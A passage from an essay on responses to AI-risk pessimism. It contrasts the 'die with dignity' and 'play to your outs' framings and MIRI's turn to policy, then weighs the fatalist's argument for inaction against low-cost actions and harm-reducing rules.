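*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should try to improve the odds. But it calls the "die with dignity" framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubts that it would help. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player, and playing to your outs means playing as if that card will turn up. This may be better for morale, though it comes close to the habit of counting on a particular miracle. The two writers disagree about which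 state of mind gets more work done, but neither recommends stopping.

MIRI did not stop working either, but its pessimism about solving the technical problem in time changed the kind of work it did. By 2024, it expected policy and communications to be a higher priority than research, and its draft treaty followed the next year.

### What the fatalist can still say

The fatalist's argument is strongest when it is limited to ordinary people, rather than claiming that nobody can make a difference. Most of us have no rare skill that an AI company needs, and we don't work alongside a president's adviser. If we refuse a job, someone else takes it. If we sign a petition, it will probably miss or pass its target by far more than one signature. Our guesses about our own influence are hard to check, and we are tempted to guess too high because we like to feel important. Companies and governments with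 billions of dollars at stake can undo much of what a campaign achieves. We could instead spend the same evenings and money on our families, or on a charity whose results are well established.

This is a strong argument, and for many people it may be right. It counts against quitting a job to slow AI down when a hundred others want that job, though not against quitting because one can't stand the work. It also counts against giving up a career for a campaign whose organizers can't name the decision they hope to change, and against judging a plan only by the size of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

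The argument for doing nothing has much less force against actions that take little effort and carry little risk, such as voting, writing to a legislator about a bill, or signing a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed. It doesn't apply to the few people who are hard to replace, including leading researchers, senior officials and the executives of AI companies. These people are also the most likely to be told that competition leaves them no choice, even though their competitors are watching what they choose.

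Predicting that AI will be built only for profit or war does not rule out work that would be useful even if the prediction came true. Someone certain that armies will buy autonomous weapons can still press for a rule that the weapons record every strike, so that investigators can find out who ordered it. Even if companies are certain to build chatbots for profit, people can still help to show which ones are harming their users.
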